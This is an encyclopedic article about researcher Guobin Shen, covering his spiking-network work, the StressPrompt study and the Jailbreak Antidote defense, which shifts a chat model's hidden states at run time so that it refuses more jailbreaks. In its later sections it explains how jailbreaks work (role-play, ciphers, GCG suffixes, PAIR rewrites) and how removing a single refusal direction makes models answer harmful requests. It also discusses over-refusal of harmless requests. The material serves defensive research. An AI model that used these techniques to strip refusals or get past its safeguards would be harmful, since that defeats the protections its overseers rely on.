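# Guobin Shen and Jailbreak Antidote: adjusting a language model's safety while it runs

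## Guobin Shen's early work on spiking neural networks, 2021–2023

Guobin Shen (申国斌) is an artificial intelligence researcher who trained at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. In AI safety he is best known for Jailbreak Antidote, which he and four colleagues published in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Jailbreak Antidote adjusts how readily a language model refuses harmful requests by changing about 5% of the model's internal state while it runs, without retraining. Before working on language models, Shen worked on spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose units accumulate input over time and send all-or-nothing pulses, as biological neurons do.

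Shen studied communication engineering at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou from 2017 to 2021 and, according to his CV, ranked first of 85 students. In September 2021 he began a doctorate at CASIA under Yi Zeng, whose Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab builds AI models on findings from neuroscience. He is also affiliated with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which hosts the code of PandaGuard, his framework for testing language models against attacks. An earlier CV lists a visit to the University of Cambridge from April 2025 to April 2026, but the later one omits it. In October 2025 he started an internship in Beijing at the Hi Lab of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. In May 2026 he still described himself on his homepage as a fifth-year doctoral student looking for a postdoctoral or industry position starting that autumn.

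### How a spiking neuron works

A unit in an ordinary artificial neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a number such as 0.73. A spiking neuron outputs only a 1 (a spike) or a 0 (no spike). Its membrane potential, named after the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, acts as a kind of memory. Incoming spikes raise the potential, and it leaks away between spikes. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the potential resets.

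The standard version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?*, write it in discrete time steps:

v(t) = v(t−1)/τ + Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

s(t) = 1 if v(t) > v_th, and 0 otherwise

Here v(t) is the neuron's potential at step t, τ is a time constant that sets how fast the potential leaks, sⱼ is the spike (1 or 0) from input neuron j, and wⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j. After the neuron itself spikes, v returns to a reset value.

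For example, a neuron with τ = 2, a threshold of 1 and a reset value of 0 might receive a weighted input of 0.6 at every step. Its potential is 0.6 after the first step. At the second step, half of that leaks away and another 0.6 arrives, which makes 0.9. At the third, the potential reaches 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the neuron fires and resets to 0. It then fires at every third step for as long as the input lasts. With an input of 0.4, the potential approaches 0.8 and the neuron never fires. When and how often the neuron fires therefore depends on the strength of the input.

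The same example shows why such a network is hard to train. Engineers train ordinary networks by backpropagation. They compute how a slight change in each weight would affect the network's error, then move the weight in the direction that lowers the error. If the input in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the potential runs 0.61, 0.915, 1.0675, and the neuron still fires at the third step. Because the output is the same, the computed slope is zero and gives no direction in which to move the weight. The slope does not exist at the threshold itself, where the output jumps from 0 to 1. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* identifies this non-differentiability as the obstacle to ordinary gradient descent in SNNs.

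The usual way around this problem is the surrogate gradient, which the survey *Evolutionary Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) also covers. The network runs forward with the true all-or-nothing step. In the backward pass, the training program replaces the step with a smooth curve and uses that curve's slope. A potential of 0.9, close to the threshold, then gives a sizeable slope, and a potential of 0.1 gives almost none. The substitution is mathematically improper, but it works well enough that deep SNNs now mostly depend on it. Shen's first journal article as lead author, published in *Patterns* in 2022, was about this problem, specifically how to adjust the backward-flowing error across neurons and time steps in a way that is closer to biology.

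### BrainCog

Much of the lab's work on SNNs runs on a common software platform, BrainCog (智脉 in Chinese). Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described it in a preprint and then in *Patterns* in 2023. Researchers use BrainCog to assemble spiking networks from ready-made parts, including neuron models, learning rules and models of particular brain areas. The neuron models vary in realism and include the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and Eugene Izhikevich's model, a pair of equations that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. Some of the learning rules need no backpropagation.

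From these parts the lab built models for five groups of cognitive functions: perception and learning, decision-making, knowledge representation and reasoning, motor control, and social cognition. One model composes melodies in a given style, another reasons about causes, and a third reduces safety risks to other agents by inferring what they are about to do. The platform also includes BORN, an engine that combines several such functions in one system. For neuroscience research, the platform simulates the whole-brain structure of mice, macaques and humans.

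So far, BrainCog is a fairly broad toolkit, in which Shen counts more than 50 working SNN algorithms. The long-term goal stated on its website is far more ambitious: artificial brains for "brain-inspired conscious living machines".

Shen is fourth author of the BrainCog paper, after Zeng, Dongcheng Zhao and Feifei Zhao. He calls himself "Lead Developer" on his homepage and "Project Lead" on his CV. According to the BrainCog release notice, the group had spent nine years on the platform, but Shen had joined less than a year before the preprint of July 2022. His titles are consistent with leading the writing of the software in its later phase, but they are weak evidence about who conceived the project.

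### Evolving neural circuits

BrainCog gave the lab neurons and rules but didn't specify how to wire them together. Most designers of SNNs copied the wiring used in deep learning, where each layer passes signals forward to the next. In brains, many connections run backwards or sideways, and excitatory neurons push their targets towards firing while inhibitory neurons hold them back. In *Brain-inspired neural circuit evolution for spiking neural networks*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued that wiring copied from deep learning keeps SNNs from doing well on complex tasks, and presented their own method, NeuEvo.

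NeuEvo evolves the pattern of connections. The search space combines forward and feedback connections with excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and four kinds of circuit can come out of it:

- forward excitation, in which a neuron drives the next one;
- forward inhibition, in which it dampens the next one;
- feedback inhibition, in which a neuron's activity comes back, through an inhibitory neuron, to quiet the neurons that caused it;
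- lateral inhibition, in which neighbors suppress each other, so that the most active one stands out.

Shen and colleagues used the networks' spikes to guide the choice of circuit, through a rule neuroscientists call spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A textbook evolutionary algorithm would instead build many candidate networks, test each on the task, and breed from the best scorers, which takes a lot of computation when every test requires training a network. Under STDP, if neuron A tends to fire just before neuron B, the connection from A to B grows stronger, since A may have helped cause B's spike. If A tends to fire just after B, the connection weakens. The rule is local, meaning it uses only the firing times of the two neurons.

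Because STDP is local, it also has no information about whether the network gave the right answer. It would reinforce a reliable firing pattern even if that pattern led the network to label every cat a truck. NeuEvo therefore combines STDP with a global error signal computed from the network's output. Local spike timing shapes the circuits, and the error signal contributes to the connection weight updates.

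Shen and colleagues used the evolved circuits to build networks for image classification and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. They report the best results to date on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on three datasets from event cameras (DVS-CIFAR10, DVS-Gesture and N-Caltech101). Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, so their data suits spiking networks well. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they claim only "advanced" performance. On the reinforcement-learning tasks, the networks did about as well as conventional ones.

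The CIFAR10 record is best read as a record among spiking networks, because conventional networks had passed 99% accuracy before 2023. The wording for ImageNet suggests that the advantage of evolved circuits shrinks on larger tasks, where it would matter most. In a Chinese Academy of Sciences news item, *Chinese Scientists Propose Strategy for Studying Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence* (2023), Zeng fairly described the work as an idea for research on general brain-inspired intelligence.

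### Are spiking networks efficient?

SNN researchers often justify these networks by their low energy use. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* gives the standard reasoning: a neuron has to collect several spikes before it fires, so many neurons are silent at any moment and the data passing through the network are sparse. Chips designed for spikes, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, can use this sparsity to save energy.

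In November 2023 Shen, Zeng and three others posted a preprint, *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, that questioned the efficiency argument for SNNs. The final version appeared at CVPR 2024, a leading computer-vision conference, where the organizers marked it as a highlight. The five researchers object that papers on SNNs usually compare them with conventional networks that nobody has tried to make efficient. Engineers have a well-tested way to do so called quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 32.

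The heart of the paper is an argument that an SNN running for T time steps does about the same work as a conventional network whose activations (the numbers its units pass on) have T bits. Suppose a unit receives the activations 3 and 2 over connections with weights w₁ and w₂. It has to compute 3w₁ + 2w₂. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10. So the unit can first take the ones column, where only the first input has a 1, and get w₁. Then it takes the twos column, where both inputs have a 1, gets w₁ + w₂, and doubles it. The total is w₁ + 2(w₁ + w₂) = 3w₁ + 2w₂, as it should be. In general:

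Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ = Σₜ 2ᵗ Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ(t)

where aⱼ(t) is bit number t of activation aⱼ. Each pass multiplies weights by zeros and ones only, which is exactly what a spiking layer does at each time step. The two kinds of network differ in how they add up the passes. A quantized network adds them across the bits, doubling as it goes, and an SNN adds them over time, with a leak.

If that is right, a fair measure of cost has to count bits wherever they occur. Shen and colleagues propose the bit budget of a connection:

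BB = T · b_w · b_s

with T the number of time steps, b_w the bits per weight and b_s the bits per spike. A typical SNN with 16-bit weights, one-bit spikes and four time steps has a budget of 64. So has a network with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations that runs once. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, they found that the energy of a single synaptic operation rises roughly in line with this budget.

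They then kept the budget fixed or lowered it, and redistributed the bits. The table includes two existing spiking designs, the convolutional SEW-ResNet-34 and the transformer Spikformer-8-512.

| Dataset and network | Bit budget | Weight bits / spike bits / time steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, SEW-ResNet-34 | 64 | 16 / 1 / 4 | 67.04% |
| ImageNet, SEW-ResNet-34 | 64 | 8 / 8 / 1 | 70.13% |
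| ImageNet, Spikformer-8-512 | 64 | 16 / 1 / 4 | 73.38% |
| ImageNet, Spikformer-8-512 | 32 | 8 / 4 / 1 | 79.37% |
| CIFAR100 | 4 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 74.13% |
| CIFAR100 | 4 | 1 / 4 / 1 | 76.90% |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | 16 | 1 / 1 / 16 | 79.8% |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | 16 | 1 / 4 / 4 | 63.1% |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | 16 | 1 / 16 / 1 | 35.8% |

On still images, adding bits to each spike works better than adding time steps. Spikformer gained six points of accuracy with half the bit budget when it ran for a single time step with more bits per spike. This is partly because a photograph does not change, so extra time steps add no new information. The ranking reverses on DVS-CIFAR10, whose event-camera recordings do capture change, and a network with one time step loses 44 points. The other two event-camera datasets fall in between. N-Caltech101, for example, did best with four time steps and four-bit spikes.

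The bit budget does not account for how often neurons fire, although a neuron that does not fire uses almost no energy on a spiking chip. Shen and colleagues therefore included a second measure, which multiplies the amount of computation by the firing rate. The standard Spikformer scores 159 billion on this measure and the quantized one 52 billion, so the quantized network is more efficient even on a measure that should favor conventional SNNs. They also found that networks with one-bit spikes were not especially sparse, and that neurons fired less often when each spike could carry more bits. On the FPGA, three ways of splitting a budget of 32 on CIFAR10 all ran at about 343 images per second, while accuracy rose from 95.45% to 96.41% as more of the budget went to bits per spike and less to time steps.

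This result is awkward for the field and for the lab. A "spiking" network that runs for one step and sends 8-bit values has neither a time dimension nor all-or-nothing pulses, and it is hard to see what separates it from an ordinary quantized network. Shen and colleagues more or less accept this, concluding that SNNs that copy the design of conventional networks behave like conventional networks with quantized activations. They want the field to move closer to neuroscience instead of chasing efficiency for its own sake. However, they ran the hardware tests on an FPGA and not on Loihi or TrueNorth, and both measures of computation count only arithmetic, so how much a purpose-built chip could save remains an open question.

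### From spikes to language models

Shen worked on biologically inspired learning algorithms and the design and training of SNNs, according to a short biography attached to Han, Zhao and Shen (2022), *Developmental Plasticity-inspired Adaptive Pruning for Deep Spiking and Artificial Neural Networks*. On his homepage in 2026, he lists the alignment of large models and their robustness against jailbreaks first. The change took about a year. In December 2023, he and his colleagues posted a preprint on language modeling with SNNs inspired by astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that support neurons in the brain. A system that links brain scans, images and language followed in 2024, then StressPrompt, a comparison of how stress affects language models and people, and in October a jailbreak attack on which he was second author. Jailbreak Antidote came next. His papers on SNNs continued to appear in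 2025.

Shen's later work involves language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers further train chat models to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

Inside the model, the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds something to the lists from the layer before, and the last layer's list for the last token determines what the model writes next. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can read the hidden states or overwrite them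 midway. Overwriting them changes the output but not the model's weights.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. Developers want models to refuse requests for help with, say, building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce harmful content that it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as part of a role-play or translate it into a rare language or a cipher. Others append apparent gibberish that a search program found by trial and error.

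Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request, often because of a single alarming word. For example, a model over-refuses if it answers with a warning about violence when a programmer asks how to kill a process, which means stopping a program. A model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks but useless, and most ways of making a model more cautious also make it refuse some ordinary requests.

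## StressPrompt: do stressful prompts affect language models as stress affects people? (2024)

Psychology textbooks often teach that people perform best under moderate stress. In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that language models do too. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. Shen examined the models' internals using representation engineering, a method for reading and changing concepts inside a model by finding directions in its hidden states. Jailbreak Antidote also uses this method.

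### Finding a direction for a concept

A direction is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. It gives the proportions in which the hidden state's numbers change as a concept, such as happiness, becomes stronger. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its name and a standard procedure. To find a direction for happiness, a researcher collects texts, usually 5 to 128, that differ in how happy they are. The researcher puts each text into a template asking how much happiness it contains, and records the hidden state at the last token, just before the model answers. The researcher then subtracts one text's state from another's, which cancels much of what the two texts share.

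The last step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of data points varies most. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two calm prompts give the states (0, 1) and (1, 0), and two tense ones give (4, 5) and (5, 4). Both numbers rise from calm to tense, so the points spread mainly along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71). This direction, the first principal component, accounts for 94% of the variance. The researcher scores a state by taking its dot product with v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each calm prompt scores about 0.7 and each tense one about 6.4.

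PCA finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels "calm" and "tense". If the tense prompts were also longer, the direction would mix tension with length. Zou and colleagues warn more generally that reading a direction this way shows only a correlation. To show that the direction affects the model's behavior, a researcher has to change the hidden state along it and see whether the behavior changes.

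Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, had made changes of this kind two months earlier. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference while the model processed a new prompt:

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₊ and h₋ are the states for the two words, and c sets the strength of the change. The model originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after the change it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Researchers call this method activation steering.

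Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, then found that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They found each direction by subtracting average hidden states, without PCA. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later identified distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, although steering along them leads to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

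### The prompts and the stress scanner

Shen and colleagues wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress. Stress and coping theory concerns how people assess a threat and deal with it, and the job demand-control model concerns how much say workers have over a demanding job. Conservation of resources theory attributes stress to losing resources or being at risk of losing them, and the effort-reward imbalance model attributes it to effort that brings too little reward.

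Twenty people then rated every prompt from 1 (minimal stress) to 10 (maximal), and the rounded average became the prompt's stress level. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the pooled ratings are, was 0.9947. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.894, where 1 is perfect. The alpha adds little, because averaging over 20 raters who agree at 0.894 gives a reliability of about 0.994 anyway. The raters clearly agreed on how stressful the prompts would be for a person, but the prompts may also have differed in other ways.

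Shen and colleagues used the prompts as system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. They tested seven models: three from Meta's Llama 3 family, two from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The ten benchmarks covered reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, emotional intelligence, bias and truthfulness. For comparison, they also ran the models with two ordinary prompts, "you are a helpful assistant" and "let's think step by step".

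The "stress scanner" applies PCA to the hidden states from all ten stress levels. The first principal component is the stress vector v, and the stress score of a hidden state h is σ = h · v. The scores followed the stress level most closely at the last token. Deeper layers separated low-stress from high-stress prompts, but early layers did not. Shen and colleagues compare the deeper layers to the prefrontal cortex, whose activity changes when people are under stress. The comparison is loose, because deeper layers tend to separate texts by meaning whatever the subject.

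By Zou and colleagues' standard, the scanner's evidence is only correlational, because Shen and colleagues report no experiment in which they added the stress vector to the hidden states and measured performance. Shen ran such an experiment in Jailbreak Antidote, using a safety direction instead of a stress vector.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives some of Shen and colleagues' results for two models. The neutral prompt is "you are a helpful assistant", and all scores are percentages.

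| Model and benchmark | Neutral prompt | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU (exam questions) | 35.07 | 27.50 | 56.02 | 55.60 | 53.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, BBH (hard reasoning) | 40.07 | 33.99 | 42.11 | 41.19 | 40.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA (graduate science) | 25.91 | 25.72 | 27.35 | 26.77 | 25.47 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH (competition problems) | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.24 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
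| Llama-3-8B, IFEval (following instructions) | 78.54 | 77.31 | 76.95 | 78.03 | 77.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 11.35 | 11.38 | 11.46 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 70.29 | 69.84 | 69.96 | 70.08 | 70.05 |
| Phi-3-mini, MATH | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.54 | 10.02 | 9.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42.83 | 41.87 | 42.54 | 42.65 | 43.16 |

Llama-3-8B's scores on BBH and GPQA do rise and then fall as stress increases. Its MMLU score, however, jumps by level 5 and mostly stays there, and at maximal stress it is still 18 points higher than with the neutral prompt. On IFEval, scores are lower at every stress level than with the neutral prompt, and lowest at level 5, although Shen and colleagues list instruction following among the abilities that moderate stress improves. They also call the effect particularly pronounced on MMLU-Pro, where Llama-3-8B's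 score hardly changes. Phi-3-mini's scores change little on any benchmark, and its best MuSR score comes at level 10.

On the other benchmarks, emotional intelligence peaked at moderate stress, bias detection got worse as stress rose, and truthfulness stayed about the same. Mistral-7B changed more gradually than Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2-7B fluctuated relatively little.

### Stress or answer format?

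Shen and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B's MATH score, which was 0.04% at level 1 and 2.93% at level 6, both close to zero. MATH was also one of six benchmarks they shared with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and its scoring had a known fault. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), a model had to end its answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." If the model used other words, the scoring program marked a correct answer as wrong.

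This badly affected the scores of Llama models. In July 2024 a forum user, invalid-access, pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B had scored only 2.72%. Another user, MaziyarPanahi, later gave its score as 31% in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, and the leaderboard's staff replied that they had corrected how the program read MATH answers.

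The leaderboard's version of MATH has 1,324 problems. If Shen and colleagues used that version, Llama-3-8B went from an average of less than one correct answer to about 39. A system prompt that made the model slightly more likely to write the required sentence could produce the whole gain. Format is at least as good an explanation as stress, though only rescoring the original answers could show which is right. Phi-3-mini's gain on MATH, from 9.21% to a peak of 10.21% at level 7, is much smaller and starts from a more reliable baseline.

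The MMLU jump is suspicious for a similar reason. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Llama-3-8B scored barely above that at level 1. Meta reports 68.4% for the model. With the neutral prompt it scored about half of that, which suggests the test setup kept the model from giving correct answers it could otherwise have given. On MMLU-Pro, it scored exactly 11.35% at levels 8, 9 and 10, with no variation between prompts. Most questions there have ten options, so the model may have given the same letter every time.

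The spread of scores within a stress level also counts against stress as the cause. At level 3, Llama-3-8B's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, even though people had rated those prompts about equally stressful, so something else in the wording must have mattered a great deal. Shen and colleagues report no control for wording, length or urgency. A prompt about a looming deadline may also imply that the answer should be short and definite, which helps on a multiple-choice test whether or not the prompt is stressful. A better comparison would use prompts of equal length and urgency that differ only in how stressful people find them.

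### The Yerkes–Dodson law in people

Shen and colleagues compare their results with the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which performance peaks at moderate stress. In the original experiment, in 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for choosing wrongly between two visual signals. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) reports that when the choice was easy, between black and white, the mice learned faster with stronger shocks. A medium shock worked best only when the choice was hard, between black and gray. In the 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb drew a single inverted U for all tasks, and later researchers mistakenly called that curve the Yerkes–Dodson law.

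Shen and colleagues cite this review for the law but draw the single curve. On BBH, scores on logic puzzles with seven objects peaked at lower stress than scores on simpler questions about dates. This finding fits the 1908 result better than the single curve does, but they report no statistical test of the pattern.

The evidence in people is mixed. *Revealing Nuanced Relationships Among Cognitive Test Anxiety, Motivation, and Self-Regulation* (2020) notes that research on test anxiety has mostly reported straight-line relationships. In *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), a trial with 303 healthy men, Weckesser, Grosskopf and colleagues stressed participants by having them hold a hand in ice water and count backwards from 2043 in steps of 17. The stress made them worse at stopping an action, whereas an earlier meta-analysis had found that stress improves stopping. It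 did not affect visual perception or switching between tasks. Because the trial compared stress with no stress, it could not show whether performance peaks at moderate stress. None of the theories it tested fully explained the results.

The 20 participants in *StressPrompt* rated the prompts but did not take the tests, so the paper's comparison with human performance relies entirely on the textbook curve.

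### Later studies of emotional prompts

Later experiments have mostly found small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put emotional sentences before questions from six benchmarks and tested three newer models, including Llama 3.3-70B. Accuracy usually changed little, though it varied more on questions about social situations. They also ran a test close to the control missing from *StressPrompt*, changing almost nothing but the intensity of the emotion. On medical exam questions, they compared "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for five other emotions. Stronger wording made only a modest difference. However, these sentences describe the user's feelings, whereas Shen's prompts describe the situation the model is supposed to be in.

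In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), Patel, Liang and colleagues graded their prompts from 1 to 10, as Shen had. No emotion changed GPT-4o mini's average accuracy by more than about 2%, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats, which are closer to stress. They threatened five models with punches, a report to HR and shutdown, and also offered tips of up to a trillion dollars. They asked each question 25 times under each condition and found no meaningful overall effect. On single questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, with no way to predict the direction. The shutdown threat was written as an email, and it lowered some Gemini models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question.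 Someone who saw only the scores might have attributed that drop to excessive stress.

Two other studies are more favorable to Shen's claim, but neither measures the same thing. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) reports that provocation raised LLaMA2's accuracy from 69.5% to 79.1% on tasks of medium difficulty, with smaller gains on easy ones. The gain peaked at medium difficulty rather than medium stress, and encouragement also helped. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a survival simulation in which trade between agents peaked at a medium cost of living. The cost of living changes how much the agents can gain from trade, so the peak may not involve anything like stress.

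### Performance and feeling

Even a clear inverted U would not show that models feel stress. Models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of how people act under pressure, and a prompt can make a model imitate that behavior.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this more directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They found vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed components that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. To check that the vectors followed meaning and not wording, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol. They also steered the model by adding vectors to descriptions of activities. Adding "blissful" made the model prefer those activities more, and adding "hostile" made it prefer them less. In another experiment, which The Decoder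 described in April 2026, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model kept failing at an impossible programming task.

Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that these directions affect behavior, but they state that this does not imply any subjective experience. Shen and colleagues do not claim that models feel stress either. They do write that the changes in the models' hidden states "mirror human responses to stress", but the only human responses they collected were ratings.

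## Jailbreak Antidote: how it works and what its authors measured, 2024–2025

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' hidden states that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They pushed the hidden states along it while the models were running, so that they would refuse more jailbreaks. Shen's team had also found a direction in the hidden states in the *StressPrompt* experiments, but never moved a model along it.

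Jailbreak Antidote builds on the observation that jailbreaks change a chat model's hidden state at the last token. For a plainly harmful request, this state resembles the states for other harmful requests, and the model refuses. A jailbreak disguises the request so that the state looks more like one for a harmless request. Shen and colleagues illustrated this with t-SNE, which draws points with thousands of coordinates on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbors together. At layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and benign prompts overlap, and jailbreak prompts form separate clusters, probably because of their unusual style. In deeper layers, the jailbreak prompts lie between the harmful and benign clusters. These maps are only suggestive because t-SNE distorts distances, but they give a reason to expect that pushing a state back toward the harmful cluster would restore the refusal.

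### Finding the direction and applying it

Shen and colleagues ran each model on a public collection of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the hidden state h at the last token, at a chosen set of layers. They left jailbreak prompts out, so the method has to work on attacks that played no part in finding the direction. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together:

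C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

Here N is the number of prompts and h̄ is the average hidden state. The safety direction d is the first principal component, the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. d has length 1 and as many coordinates as the hidden state.

The next step is a mask m, a list of ones and zeros. It has a 1 for the k% of coordinates where d is largest in absolute value, and a 0 everywhere else. With k = 5, the mask keeps about 205 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3-8B. When a new prompt arrives, the program changes the hidden state at the last token:

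h′ = h + α (d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates, and the scaling factor α sets how far the state moves. The model then continues from h′ instead of h. The method adjusts the state this way at every chosen layer, and the adjustments accumulate because each layer adds to the state it receives.

A positive α makes a refusal more likely because it moves the model's state toward the harmful side, and the model refuses when its state resembles the states for harmful requests. PCA does not determine whether d or −d points toward that side, since both fit the data equally well, so someone has to check where the harmful prompts lie.

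PCA finds the direction of largest variance, so d might not separate harmful from benign prompts. Suppose equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts differ by 2 on one coordinate and do not otherwise vary on it, which gives a variance of 1. If differences in prompt length produce a variance of 1.5 on another coordinate, PCA returns the length direction, and a push along it might not improve safety. Arditi and colleagues reduced this risk by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

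Shen and colleagues checked their direction, d, by taking its dot product with the hidden states of benign and harmful prompts in four models. The two groups differed most clearly at the last token. They overlap in early layers, where the first component probably captures something other than harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state h has only four coordinates, (1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 0.3), and the direction d is (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The state's position along d is the dot product of h and d, 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.48. The table shows the results with and without a mask that keeps only the largest coordinate.

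| Coordinates changed | α | New state h′ | Position along d | Push along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | (2.8, −1.4, 1.1, 0.5) | 2.48 | 2.00 |
| Largest only | 2 | (2.8, −2.0, 0.5, 0.3) | 2.10 | 1.62 |
| Largest only | 2.47 | (3.22, −2.0, 0.5, 0.3) | 2.48 | 2.00 |

The push along d equals α times the sum of the squares of the kept coordinates. In this example, the largest coordinate contributes 0.9² = 0.81, or 81% of the full push. In a real model, the share depends on how unequal the coordinates are. If all of them were the same size, 5% of them would account for 5% of the push. If their values followed a bell curve, the largest 5% would account for about 28%. Shen and colleagues show that d has a long tail, with a few coordinates much larger than the rest, but they do not report what share of the push those coordinates produce.

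The mask therefore weakens the shift unless α is raised to compensate, so comparing 5% with 100% at the same α also compares a weaker shift with a stronger one.

### Does 5% work as well as 100%?

Shen and colleagues judged each setting by two numbers. The defense success rate (DSR) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model does not answer harmfully. The win rate is how often, on ordinary requests, a judge prefers the defended model's answers to the undefended model's, so 50% means no change.

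Two findings in Jailbreak Antidote seem to conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% of the coordinates gave nearly the same results as changing all of them. But the paper also reports that changing all of them sharply reduced the win rate, while changing 5% hardly affected it.

The worked example shows how both can be true. The sharp drop appears when the settings share the same α, because the full vector then has a stronger effect and causes more refusals. The near-identical results come from a plot of DSR against win rate, in which each line covers many values of α. This plot allows a fairer comparison, between win rates at the same DSR, and it supports the claim that 5% is enough. On other models, Shen and colleagues found a better balance at 1% or 5% than with broader changes, and little safety gain at 0.5%, though a larger α might have made up for some of that.

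Shen and colleagues also tried choosing the coordinates at random, and choosing the largest worked better in the vast majority of cases. But random coordinates give a much weaker push: in the worked example, one coordinate chosen at random gives an average push of 0.5, against 1.62 for the largest. They list one range of α for each model and no separate range for random selection, so part of the advantage may come from the stronger push.

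Jailbreak Antidote concludes that models encode safety information sparsely, but its evidence doesn't establish this. Some coordinates of a hidden state can vary a lot on almost any text, and PCA would give them large weights regardless of subject. A comparison with a direction for an unrelated concept, such as formality, would have shown whether the long tail of weights has anything to do with safety.

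### How they tested it

The main experiment covered nine chat models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three Llama models, three Qwen models, two of Google's Gemma models and Phi-3-mini. Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with ten attacks. Five were popular jailbreak prompts from a website, mostly asking the model to play an unrestricted character, and two put the request in the past or future tense. The other three came from automated searches, including GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, and PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request until it works.

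The prompts used to find the safety direction came from a different dataset. The two sets share very little wording, with a similarity of 0.038 on a standard word-frequency measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Jailbreak Antidote competed with six defenses that need no retraining:

- In-context learning puts examples of good behavior in the prompt.
- Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly.
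- Paraphrase has another model reword the prompt.
- The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable, such as gibberish.
- SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results.
- SemanticSmoothLLM does the same with copies that keep the meaning.

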